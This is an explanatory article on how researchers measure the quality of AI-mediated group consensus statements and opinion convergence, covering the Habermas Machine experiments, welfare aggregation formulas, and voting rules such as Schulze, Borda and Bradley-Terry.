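# Measuring the quality of group consensus statements and opinion convergence

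## What a consensus experiment produces and what can be measured

A group consensus statement is a short text meant to express what the members of a group can jointly accept. Juries, citizens' assemblies and diplomatic conferences have to write such statements, and researchers now also produce them in experiments. A small group answers a contested question, a mediator (a person or an AI system) drafts a statement from the answers, and the researchers try to judge how good the statement is. Usually they also want to know whether the members' opinions converged, meaning that the opinions were less spread out after the deliberation than before.

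### No answer key

There is no correct answer to check a consensus statement against. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with summarising a news article, where a reader can check the summary against the facts in the article. A consensus statement can be checked only against the opinions of particular people, and those people disagree. Earlier work on summarising opinions, much of it on product reviews, only asked outside raters whether a summary made sense. Bakker and colleagues went back to the people who had written the opinions.

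Approval is only a stand-in for quality, because people can approve a text for being vague or because they are tired of arguing. Agreement doesn't reliably indicate a right answer either, even when one exists. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle with a single correct solution. In 24 groups every member ended on the same answer, and in 13 of them that answer was wrong. On a question like the voting age, nobody can check whether the agreed answer is right, so experimenters collect several imperfect measures and compare them.

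### The Habermas Machine protocol

The best-known design comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a Google DeepMind study published in *Science*. They built an AI mediator and called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A session takes about an hour, during which a group of typically five people works through three questions. It runs like this:

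1. Each participant rates a position statement for every question. This is the question put as a claim, for example "We should lower the voting age to 16".
2. For the first question, each participant has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average is 65.
3. The system drafts several candidate statements from the opinions. Participants rate how far they agree with each one, rate how well it argues regardless of their own view, and rank the candidates. A ranked-choice election picks the winner.
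4. Participants read the winner and privately write critiques of it.
5. The system drafts revised candidates from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and participants rate and rank again.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.
7. A short survey asks whether and how their views changed. The group then moves on to the next question.
8. After the last question, everyone rates the position statements a second time.

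The participants never talk to one another. Professional mediators call this arrangement a caucus, in which the mediator hears each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. It keeps a loud participant from dominating, but people cannot hear each other's tone, see each other's gestures or get to know one another in person. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

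The system consists of two language models adapted from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model. A text generator with 70 billion parameters writes 16 drafts. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters takes in one participant's written opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that participant would agree with the draft. The system uses these predictions to estimate how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, then counts the estimated rankings as votes to choose a winner. It repeats this procedure several times to fill the slate that participants see and vote on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that one could also build such a system from prompted chatbots, without training special models.

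Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained both models on the ratings and rankings of earlier participants, with group approval as the goal. High approval in the final experiments therefore shows that the training worked, which was far from certain beforehand. Convergence was never a training target, so finding it is more independent evidence than high approval that the mediation has an effect.

The researchers collected data from 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom between January and August 2023. Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, provided another 200, who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The researchers excluded questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The results describe mostly online volunteers discussing less inflammatory questions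 about British policy, with a mediator several model generations behind those of 2026.

The findings on how well the machine writes may no longer apply to current systems, but researchers still use the design and its data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses opinion texts from the 2023 experiment to test how vulnerable and robust machine-written collective statements are. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, and objects that the protocol still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

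### The statement and the people

A session produces data about a text and about the members. The ratings, rankings and final choices show whether the members accept the text, and with further questions they can show whether it is fair and clear. A text is more specific when it commits to particular actors, actions, amounts or conditions. *Agora* (2026), a study of teaching people to find consensus, scores specificity from 0 (no clear stance) to 3 (several interdependent parameters) and tracks the quality of a statement separately from its support. The data about the members are their two ratings of each position statement, one before and one after.

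Everyone in a group can support a statement without anyone changing their mind, as an invented example shows. Five neighbours rate the claim "The council should close Market Street to cars" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their ratings are 2, 2, 6, 6 and 7. A mediator proposes that the council count the traffic and close the street on Sundays for a six-month trial before deciding. All five rate this proposal 6, but when asked again about the original claim, they give the same ratings as before.

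Suppose instead that the mediator had written a vague paragraph saying that transport matters and views differ. All five participants rate it 3. After reading and considering their neighbours' reasons, the two opponents each change their answer on closing the street from 2 to 5. The group's answers are now 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, all on one side of the issue, so opinions have converged even though the statement is useless.

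Something like the first outcome is common in real data. In the surveys that Tessler and colleagues ran at the end of each round, participants reported no change of view 60.3% of the time, yet 66.6% of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. These figures add up to 126.9%, so in at least a quarter of cases participants preferred the group's statement while reporting that their view had not changed.

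Other experiments produce no statement to rate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide a budget among three charities. Each member privately wrote down a division before the discussion and another after it. The paper measures consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard index of agreement between raters that is highest when their numbers are identical, and its main result is the change in alpha between the two divisions. This measures convergence directly, but not whether the group could have put its agreement into words.

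### How to read the numbers

Most ratings in this field use a 7-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neutral" (4) to "strongly agree" (7). An endorsement rating records how far a participant agrees with a statement. Converting such ratings into a percentage of supporters requires a cutoff. Bakker and colleagues count 5, 6 and 7 as agreement and exclude neutral answers from the calculation. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) uses importance ratings from a Delphi study, a survey that questions its participants over several rounds. It counts only 6 and 7 and includes every valid rating in the denominator. A statement that five people rate 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 would score 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

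Measured agreement depends just as much on who counts as a member. Shao got the figure of 24 agreeing groups in 100 by carrying forward the last recorded answer of members who had gone quiet. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and leaving them out raises the share of groups in full agreement to 57%.

Ratings are also noisy. Bakker and colleagues showed every statement to every participant twice and excluded people whose two sets of ratings matched too poorly. That left 1,164 of the 1,687 participants in their evaluations, so their results describe the more consistent raters. The labels on the scale also may not be evenly spaced. The distance from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" may differ from the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree", so they used a statistical model that relies only on the order of the labels.

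In a paired comparison, participants say only which of two statements they prefer, which avoids some of these problems. Researchers can also extract pairs from ratings. For example, six rated statements give 15 pairs, minus any ties. A source's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In Tessler and colleagues' trial comparing a machine with human mediators, the machine's win rate was 56%. This figure is relative, so it would be the same whether participants liked both statements or neither.

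A different sample of people would have produced a slightly different win rate, and a confidence interval indicates how different. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the same trial, a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and questions estimated the preference for the machine at 57.5%, with an interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so luck is a poor explanation for the preference, though the true advantage could be small because the lower end is close to 50%.

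Before-and-after measurements need a control group of people who are measured at the same times but do not receive the treatment. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people in the United States discuss a policy in groups of three, with no mediator to draft a statement. Beforehand, some talked to a chatbot that prompted them to examine their own reasoning, some answered written prompts alone, and the control group watched an unrelated seven-minute video. The control group's opinions also shifted after the discussion. If the researchers had measured only the chatbot users, before and after the session, they could easily have credited the chatbot with change that discussion brings about anyway.

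The right control depends on the claim being tested. Tessler and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of mediation from the effect of exposure to other people's views, so they had 372 additional participants read and rate one another's opinions without a group statement.

Some measures use only the text. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, Tessler and colleagues computed embeddings of a sentence affirming the position and a sentence denying it, drew a line between the two, and located every opinion and group statement along that line. The locations of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the position statement, accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. This is accurate enough to compare hundreds of texts, but too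 rough to determine what any one person thinks.

### Agreeing, being represented and living with it

The wording of the question can change a result as much as the arithmetic. Tessler and colleagues asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement. An experimenter could instead ask whether it represents the group fairly, or whether participants can live with it. Suppose the two opponents on Market Street dislike even a Sunday trial. They might rate their personal agreement at 3 but still say that the statement represents the five of them fairly and that they can live with it. The same statement would then score 60% on agreement and 100% on both fairness and acceptability.

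The human-mediator trial shows this gap. Participants personally agreed more with the machine's statements than with those of the human mediators, but 155 outside raters found no statistical difference in how fairly the two summarised the group's opinions. The comparison isn't clean, because different people answered the two questions. Still, anyone who used personal agreement to measure how fair a summary was would have credited the machine with an advantage that the outside raters did not find.

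The case for asking what people can live with comes from engineering. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, tries to reach decisions without voting. If a chair asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?", people will raise objections, but if the chair asks "Can anyone not live with choice A?", the answers will mostly come from people who think that A cannot work. For Resnick, consensus requires only that people find the choice acceptable, even if they prefer another. But a lack of objections can also mislead, because some people stop objecting when they run out of energy, which Resnick regards as capitulation, and a proposal may meet no objections because nobody cares about it.

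Experimenters have noticed the same ambiguity in their own results. Bakker and colleagues say that "consent" may be a better term for the share of a group that agrees with a candidate statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, not because it matches their own view. A rating of 6 could mean either, so experimenters need to ask a separate question to find out which.

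## Ratings of agreement with the statement

To compare statements, an experimenter has to combine the group members' ratings of each statement into one number. The mean is the obvious choice. Other options are the minimum, which is the rating of the least satisfied member, and the share agreeing, which is the percentage of members who rate the statement 5 or above. The unanimity rate is calculated over a whole experiment, as the percentage of rounds (one group discussing one question) in which every member agreed with a statement.

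Experimenters can calculate a win rate over people or over groups. When they count people, a source gets one win for each member who prefers its statement. When they count groups, they first take the mean or minimum of the group's ratings for each statement, and the source with the higher figure wins that group.

These summaries can rank statements differently. Suppose a group rates statement A at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and statement B at 7, 7, 7, 6 and 2. Four of the five members prefer B, so B wins 80% of the comparisons, and it has the higher mean, 5.8 against 5. But everyone agrees with A, while one member rejects B.

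### How much the unhappy member counts

Economists have a family of formulas for deciding how heavily to count the people who are worst off. Bakker and colleagues used it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* to score a statement for a whole group:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1)$$

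$$W_1(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\sqrt[n]{u_1u_2\cdots u_n}$$

Here *n* is the number of members, *u* with a subscript is how much each member agrees, and α (alpha) is a number the experimenter picks. When α = 0, the exponents are 1 and the formula gives the ordinary mean. As α rises, low ratings count for more, and the result approaches the lowest rating as α grows without limit.

At α = 2, the calculation replaces each rating with 1 divided by that rating. A 7 becomes 0.14 and a 2 becomes 0.5, so a member who gives a 2 contributes three and a half times as much to the sum as one who gives a 7. Averaging the five fractions for statement B gives 0.219, and dividing 1 by that average gives 4.57, the harmonic mean.

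| Summary | Statement A (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | Statement B (7, 7, 7, 6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5 | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5 | 5.28 |
| Harmonic mean (α = 2) | 5 | 4.57 |
| Minimum (α = infinity) | 5 | 2 |
| Share agreeing | 100% | 80% |

The order reverses at an α of about 1.4, and the ratings don't determine whether the experimenter should choose a value above or below that. Economists call the mean the utilitarian rule and the minimum the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that makes the worst-off member as well off as possible.

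For any α between those two extremes, the answer also depends on where the scale starts. Numbering the same seven labels from 0 to 6 changes the geometric means to 4 for A and 4.04 for B, which nearly eliminates B's lead. With this numbering, a single "strongly disagree" makes a statement's geometric mean zero, however much the other raters like it.

Every version of the formula also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call this assumption questionable and point out that it may reward exaggeration. In a group of five, a member who switches from 7 to 1 lowers the mean by 1.2 points, but under the Rawlsian rule that member alone can bring the statement's score down to 1. The later Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which don't record how strongly people feel.

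### The 2022 experiment

Bakker and colleagues wanted a language model that could write statements a particular group would agree with. They started from 152 handwritten questions on British politics and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more, of which they kept 2,922. They sorted these by topic and set aside 302 questions on topics that were not used in training.

Participants in groups of four or five rated the position statement and wrote an opinion. They then rated each candidate statement on two 7-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. The instructions described a high-quality statement as one that was clear and coherent and justified its position, whether or not the rater agreed with it.

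The researchers fine-tuned the text generator on drafts that participants had rated as well written. They ignored agreement at this stage so that new drafts would still take a variety of stances, and used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. Like the later Habermas Machine, the finished system chooses among 16 drafts, but it simply picks the one with the highest predicted mean agreement.

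They compared this full system with three simpler ones. The first was the same fine-tuned generator writing a single draft, with no selection. The other two used the original Chinchilla with a written prompt, one with three worked examples and one with none. Each system wrote two candidates per round, and participants rated all of them. The main comparison involved 530 people in groups of five, and another 267 people in groups of four worked on the unseen topics.

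Groups preferred the full system to both prompted models more than 70% of the time. In a separate experiment with 224 people, its win rates were 79.9% against the model prompted with examples and 82.0% against the one prompted without them. It also won on the lowest rating in each group, although it had chosen its drafts by the mean. Win rates on the unseen topics were similar.

Most of the gain in the main comparison came from fine-tuning. According to a statistical model of the individual ratings, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% over the model prompted with examples, while selecting among 16 drafts added only about 13%. On the unseen topics, the figures were about 42% and 30%. Tessler and colleagues report that when the same laboratory later removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time, the selection step mattered most. The relative contributions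 found in 2022 may therefore not hold generally.

A second comparison was between machine-written statements and the participants' own opinions. In groups of four, each person rated three candidate statements and the anonymous opinions of the other three members. People rated the candidates higher on average than the opinions 78% of the time. They rated their favourite candidate above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unseen topics. Scoring above the average opinion is fairly easy, since nobody wrote those opinions to win over a group. The comparison of favourites is a harder test because each person had three chances to find an opinion close to their own.

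### Starting from disagreement

Win rates are relative, so Bakker and colleagues also looked at how often the system brought people together. They restricted this analysis to the roughly half of rounds that were divisive, meaning that at least one member was on each side of the position statement. For each system, they measured the share of candidates that were less divisive than the position statement and the share of rounds in which at least one candidate won every member's agreement.

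| System | Candidates less divisive than the position statement | Divisive rounds with a unanimously supported candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted, three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted, no examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The first comparison treats position statements and candidates slightly differently. A position statement that everyone rejects counts as undivisive because the group shares the same view of it, but a candidate gets credit only for agreement, since a text that everyone rejects does not express a consensus.

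The paper's most quotable figure is 40.8%, but the other results in its column matter as much. A 2022 model with a short prompt and no training for the task found a unanimously supported statement in about a third of divisive rounds. Training and selection raised that share to 40.8%, a gain of 7 points. The 95% intervals overlap (35.4% to 46.2% and 28.7% to 39.2%), but because all the systems faced the same groups, the overlap alone doesn't show whether the difference is real.

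In one published round, the candidate statement that looked less like a compromise received higher ratings. Four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, though one of them wanted an exception to protect children, and the fourth supported it. The full system's candidate supported a ban in public places and opposed one in the home. It received ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7 (mean 5.5, minimum 3). The fine-tuned generator without selection produced a candidate that supported a ban only in homes with children. It received 4, 6, 2 and 4 (mean 4, minimum 2).

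So the statement that scored better on both summary measures was more or less the majority's view. The supporter of the ban somewhat disagreed with it, but one mild disagreement lowers a group's mean rating only slightly.

### Three welfare rules, one result

The choice of α makes a large difference in the worked example, so it ought to matter in practice too. Bakker and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the system chose among its drafts by the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum of the predicted ratings. They expected the drafts chosen by each rule to score highest on that same measure once people had rated them.

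None of the three rules outperformed the others on its own measure. In the only comparison that chance did not easily explain, the drafts chosen for their mean rating had higher minimum ratings than the drafts chosen for their minimum. The researchers think that choosing by the mean already raises the rating of the least satisfied member, so all three rules select similar text.

Prediction error is probably also part of the explanation. Errors partly cancel in a mean of five predictions, but the minimum depends entirely on the lowest one, which may be low only because the reward model misjudged that person. A more accurate reward model, or more divided groups, could well produce a different result. The experiment is a reason to doubt that this system could carry out its designers' rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule matters.

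### Did the statement fit this group?

A system could earn high ratings by writing sensible paragraphs that nearly everybody likes, without reading anyone's opinion. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues left out one or two of a group's five opinions when generating some of the candidate statements. All five members rated these statements without being told that any opinions were missing.

Members whose opinions were not given to the model agreed with the candidate statements 0.47 points less on the 7-point scale than the other members did (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The excluded members apparently thought the statements were just as well written but agreed with them less, as one would expect if the system was using what people wrote and not merely producing pleasant text.

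This test is clever, and other experimenters could easily copy it. But the gap is small, since people whose opinions had no influence on the text rated it only half a point lower than the rest did. Part of the reason must be that members often share a view, so a statement written for four of them also suits the fifth. People may also approve of generic text, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Showing a group a statement written for another group on the same question would come closer to separating them.

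Agreement ratings also don't measure where a statement's wording came from. In one published example, which the researchers picked at random, the question is whether the government should subsidise house prices. The full system's statement is one sentence in favour followed by one participant's entire opinion, word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". If the other four participants liked that opinion, the statement would score as high as a real synthesis of all five views.

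### Revising after criticism

In each round with the Habermas Machine, participants make a final choice between the first winning statement and the one revised after members' critiques. Tessler and colleagues recorded this choice for three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all. The three sets chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, and the preference remained after the researchers adjusted for its length.

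That could be an illusion, because people tend to value things they have worked for (effort justification), and the participants had spent several minutes writing critiques. They had also seen the revised statement last. So the researchers recruited another 245 people, in 50 groups, and had them all write critiques. These groups then judged statements from a system that had received the critiques and from one that had not.

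Everyone had now put in the same work before seeing either kind of statement. The groups still gave higher rankings to the statements based on their critiques, again after adjustment for length. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques improved the text. People may have preferred these statements partly because they recognised their own points in them, but that is hardly a fault in a statement meant to represent them.

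### High ratings without much agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought than objecting. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or yes-saying. It inflates every absolute measure of agreement, including the share of people who agree and the unanimity rate. It distorts comparisons between two statements much less, because a yes-sayer rates both too highly.

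Bakker and colleagues did not test for yes-saying. Their filter for inconsistent raters would not catch it either, because a person who reliably gives 6 to the statements they like and 5 to those they dislike is consistent. This is another reason to compare the 40.8% with the figures for the simpler systems, whose statements went to the same people. Adding a statement that contradicts one of the candidates would check for yes-saying directly. If someone agrees both that the council should close Market Street and that it should keep the street open, their agreement is weak evidence of what they think.

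In their trial against human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected its rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings. This may be because a longer text has room for a sentence that pleases each member. But length does not fully explain people's preferences. When Bakker and colleagues predicted which of two candidates a person would prefer, their reward model did better than always picking the longer one.

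Polished writing may also raise agreement ratings. The full system in the 2022 experiment received more "excellent quality" ratings than its rivals, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred its statements. In the exclusion test, agreement fell while quality ratings barely changed, so raters were not simply giving the same answer to both questions. But the test concerns the gap between included and excluded members, so it doesn't show how much polished writing contributed to the ratings that both gave. Bakker and colleagues also raise the reverse possibility, that people call a text good because they agree with it. Since the generator learned from quality ratings, confident or authoritative participants could then have more influence over what it writes.

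Raters' beliefs about a statement's source may also affect their ratings, since the Habermas Machine's participants knew they were judging an algorithm's work. In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that the machine's apparent objectivity could have affected how people judged the process. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test the effect of the perceived source by showing people the same text, attributed to a machine for some and to a person for others.

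The choice of questions can change an average rating more than any of this. In about half of the rounds in the main 2022 comparison, everyone who took a side was on the same side from the start, so a mediator only had to restate what they already thought. The same was true of 63% of rounds on the unseen topics. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, Tessler and colleagues found some initial disagreement in about 77% of rounds. An average endorsement of 5.5 would mean different things in these settings. Reporting divisive rounds separately, as Bakker and colleagues did, removes the easiest cases, although a group that splits four to one between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" still counts as divisive.

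Both systems were trained on the kind of rating later used to evaluate them. Bakker and colleagues tested theirs on new people and unseen topics, which rules out the possibility that it just memorised particular answers. But it may still have learned which habits of style get a 6 from British crowd workers rather than how to find agreement. Tessler and colleagues warn that, with much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

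Participants can also learn to manipulate the system, which relies on them writing what they think. Someone who writes a more extreme opinion than they hold may pull the statement in their direction, and can then honestly rate it a 7. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn to do this through repeated use, even without understanding how the machine works, and they call for research on how to detect it.

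### Is agreement the right thing to want?

These problems all concern whether the ratings measure agreement. Several critics of the Habermas Machine think agreement is the wrong target, even if the ratings measure it well.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas. He holds that people who deliberate must be open to agreement, giving reasons and listening to them rather than only trying to get their way. It doesn't follow that a discussion ought to end in agreement, and in a 2022 article Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". On this view, a group may have deliberated well if its members discover that their positions are irreconcilable, but a researcher who goes by endorsement ratings would record that session as a failure.

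Palomo Hernández's second complaint is that the welfare formula, by maximising predicted agreement, takes people's preferences as given and only looks for the text that best satisfies them. In deliberation, people are supposed to work out what their preferences should be by arguing with others, but the participants here never argue with anyone.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Zaghouani says Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

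In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation is partly meant to foster respect, trust and empathy between participants. The Habermas Machine study did not measure whether participants' attitudes towards one another changed. Without that measurement, Sætra argues, one can't tell whether the machine resolved any disagreement or only found wording that participants could accept, creating an "illusion of consensus".

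Tessler and colleagues defend the aim on practical grounds, because people need some agreement before they can act together. They also reply that a group statement can set out the range of opinions in the group rather than a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". In their 2026 paper, they suggest that common ground might also be a list of what the group does and doesn't agree on, which could serve as the agenda for the next discussion. Or it might be what political theorists call meta-consensus, where people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content.

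Endorsement does not necessarily reward only uniformity, because people who disagree can all endorse an accurate description of their disagreement. For example, the five neighbours on Market Street could all give a 7 to a statement like this: "Three of us want to close the street and two do not. We all want fewer accidents, but we disagree about whether the shops would lose trade." They could do so without conceding anything, and the group would then know what it disagrees about.

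But this reply makes the ratings harder to average. A 7 for a statement that records disagreement means "yes, this is accurate", whereas a 7 for "We should close the street" means "yes, let's do it", so an average of the two measures neither accuracy nor support. An experimenter who wants to use the reply would have to separate records of disagreement from shared positions before averaging. The reply may also describe what such a machine could write better than what this one usually wrote, because when the 2026 paper lists the forms common ground can take, it associates the 2024 experiment with the statement of shared values that begins "We believe".

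The evidence on Sætra's point is mixed. Surveys after the 2024 sessions asked about more than endorsement. According to Tessler and colleagues, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This partly answers whether people came away understanding the other side. But the 2026 paper acknowledges that anonymous mediation leaves little room for trust or empathy, and treats it as an open question whether a proposal needs them to last.

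Zaghouani proposes combining the endorsement score with three other terms: credit for covering each cluster of opinions in the group, extra credit for covering the minority clusters, and a penalty for omitting critiques that participants had flagged as important. The proposal is a system design that has not yet been tested in an experiment. Someone would still have to choose the weight of each term, and Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree on acceptable ranges before the deliberation begins.

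## Ranking candidate statements and choosing a winner

Participants often give several statements the same rating. If someone rates three candidate statements 5, 5 and 6, an experimenter can't tell which of the two 5s they prefer. In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues therefore asked participants to rank the candidates as well as rate them. Ranking makes people choose between statements they find almost equally good. Using rankings also avoids assuming that one person's 6 means the same as another's. To train the reward model, the researchers split the rankings into pairwise comparisons.

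But a ranking doesn't show whether people approve of any of the statements. Suppose the mediator on Market Street produces three drafts so poor that all five neighbours would rate each of them 1 or 2. The neighbours can still rank the drafts, and a poor one will win. Without the ratings, nobody could tell this group from one that liked all three drafts.

### The Schulze method

With two candidates, a group can follow the majority. With three or more, the majorities can contradict one another even though every individual ranking makes sense. Suppose nine participants rank statements X, Y and Z like this:

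- Four people rank them X, Y, Z.
- Three people rank them Y, Z, X.
- Two people rank them Z, X, Y.

Six of the nine prefer X to Y, seven prefer Y to Z, and five prefer Z to X. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever statement the mediator picks, most of the group would prefer a specific alternative.

Tessler and colleagues used a rule that can handle cycles. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997, and according to Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, more than 200 organisations now use it. It works as follows:

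1. For every pair of statements, count how many people prefer each one, and keep the majority's direction as a link. Here the links are X over Y (6), Y over Z (7) and Z over X (5).
2. Join links into paths. A path is as strong as its weakest link. Most people don't prefer X to Z directly, but the path from X to Y to Z has links of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6.
3. For each pair, compare the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other. The statement with the stronger path defeats the other.
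4. The winner is the statement that no other statement defeats.

| Pair | Strongest path from the first to the second | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 6 (direct) | 5 (through Z) | X defeats Y |
| X and Z | 6 (through Y) | 5 (direct) | X defeats Z |
| Y and Z | 7 (direct) | 5 (through X) | Y defeats Z |

X wins. In effect, the method discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, the five people who prefer Z to X, and keeps the two larger ones. When there is no cycle and one statement beats every other head to head, that statement always wins.

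### Borda count and the Bradley-Terry model

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points for places:

$$B(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(m-r_i(a)\bigr)$$

Here *m* is the number of candidates, *n* is the number of participants, and *r* is the place that participant *i* gives to statement *a*. With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. In the example above, X and Y tie on 10 points and Z gets 7.

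Under the Borda count, a statement's points equal the number of paired comparisons it wins. X beats Y on six ballots and Z on four, so it wins 10 of 18 comparisons, or 56%. An experimenter who ranks statements by average win rate is therefore using the Borda count, perhaps unknowingly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the rule favours broad acceptability over intense support from a narrower majority. That seems right for a consensus statement, but they also mention the classic complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

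The Bradley-Terry model gives every statement a score *s* and treats each choice between two statements as partly random:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}$$

The left side is the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b*. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Nobody has to compare every pair, but scores on a single scale cannot represent a cycle.

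Halpern and colleagues prove that, with full data on every pair and a free choice of score for each statement, the Bradley-Terry model ranks statements in the same order as the Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, a statement's predicted average win rate must equal its observed average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a statement with more wins gets a higher score. In the nine-person example, X and Y have the same number of wins, so they get equal scores, and the fitted model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, although six of the nine prefer X.

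Different ranking rules can give similar results, as Schulze and Bradley-Terry did in the *Habermolt* comparison. The two rules differ most when the pool contains several versions of the same statement.

### When drafts are nearly the same

Suppose nine people choose between X and Y, and five prefer X. X wins under any of these rules. The mediator then adds a copy of Y with slightly worse wording. The five X supporters rank X first, Y second and the copy third, while the other four rank Y first, the copy second and X third.

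The Borda count now gives Y 13 points, X 10 and the copy 4, so Y wins. Nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, but Y's four supporters now rank X two places below Y, while X's five supporters still rank Y only one place below X. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same ballots also puts Y first, and it estimates that 62% of people prefer Y to X, when only 44% do. Under the Schulze method, X still wins because it beats both Y and the copy by five to four.

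Copies can also hurt the statement they resemble. Suppose five people prefer X, four prefer Y, and each person votes only for their favourite. If the pool also contains a copy of X, the five X supporters may split three to two between X and the copy, and Y wins with four votes.

Voting theorists call a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks any outside candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing clones doesn't change whether one of them wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. Schulze proves that his method has this property, and Tessler and colleagues chose it so that very similar statements would not split the vote.

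The property matters more for machine-written drafts than for most human elections. When a language model answers the same prompt many times, it tends to repeat a few basic answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer then depends on how the model samples text as much as on what people want. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a round about compulsory voting in which all the revised candidates differed from the previous winner only in minor details.

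There is evidence that copies also distort rankings at a larger scale. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between pairs of answers. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated adding ten copies of a carefully chosen competitor to data from one such leaderboard. This raised some chatbots by as many as 15 places, though usually by between one and seven. Copies in a consensus experiment arise by accident rather than by deliberate choice, so their effect should be less systematic.

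One remedy is to keep the Bradley-Terry model but give similar texts less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of fitting the model is sensitive to near-copies and that the weighted version is not. In their test on answers to a single prompt, judged by language models, near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. The Habermas Machine instead uses Bradley-Terry in its reward model to predict each person's preferences separately, then combines these predictions with the Schulze method.

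Independence of clones gives a group limited protection because it covers only drafts that every participant ranks next to each other. If one neighbour ranks X between two paraphrases of Y because only one paraphrase includes the word "trial", the paraphrases are no longer clones and the guarantee no longer applies. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call the property brittle for this reason in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.

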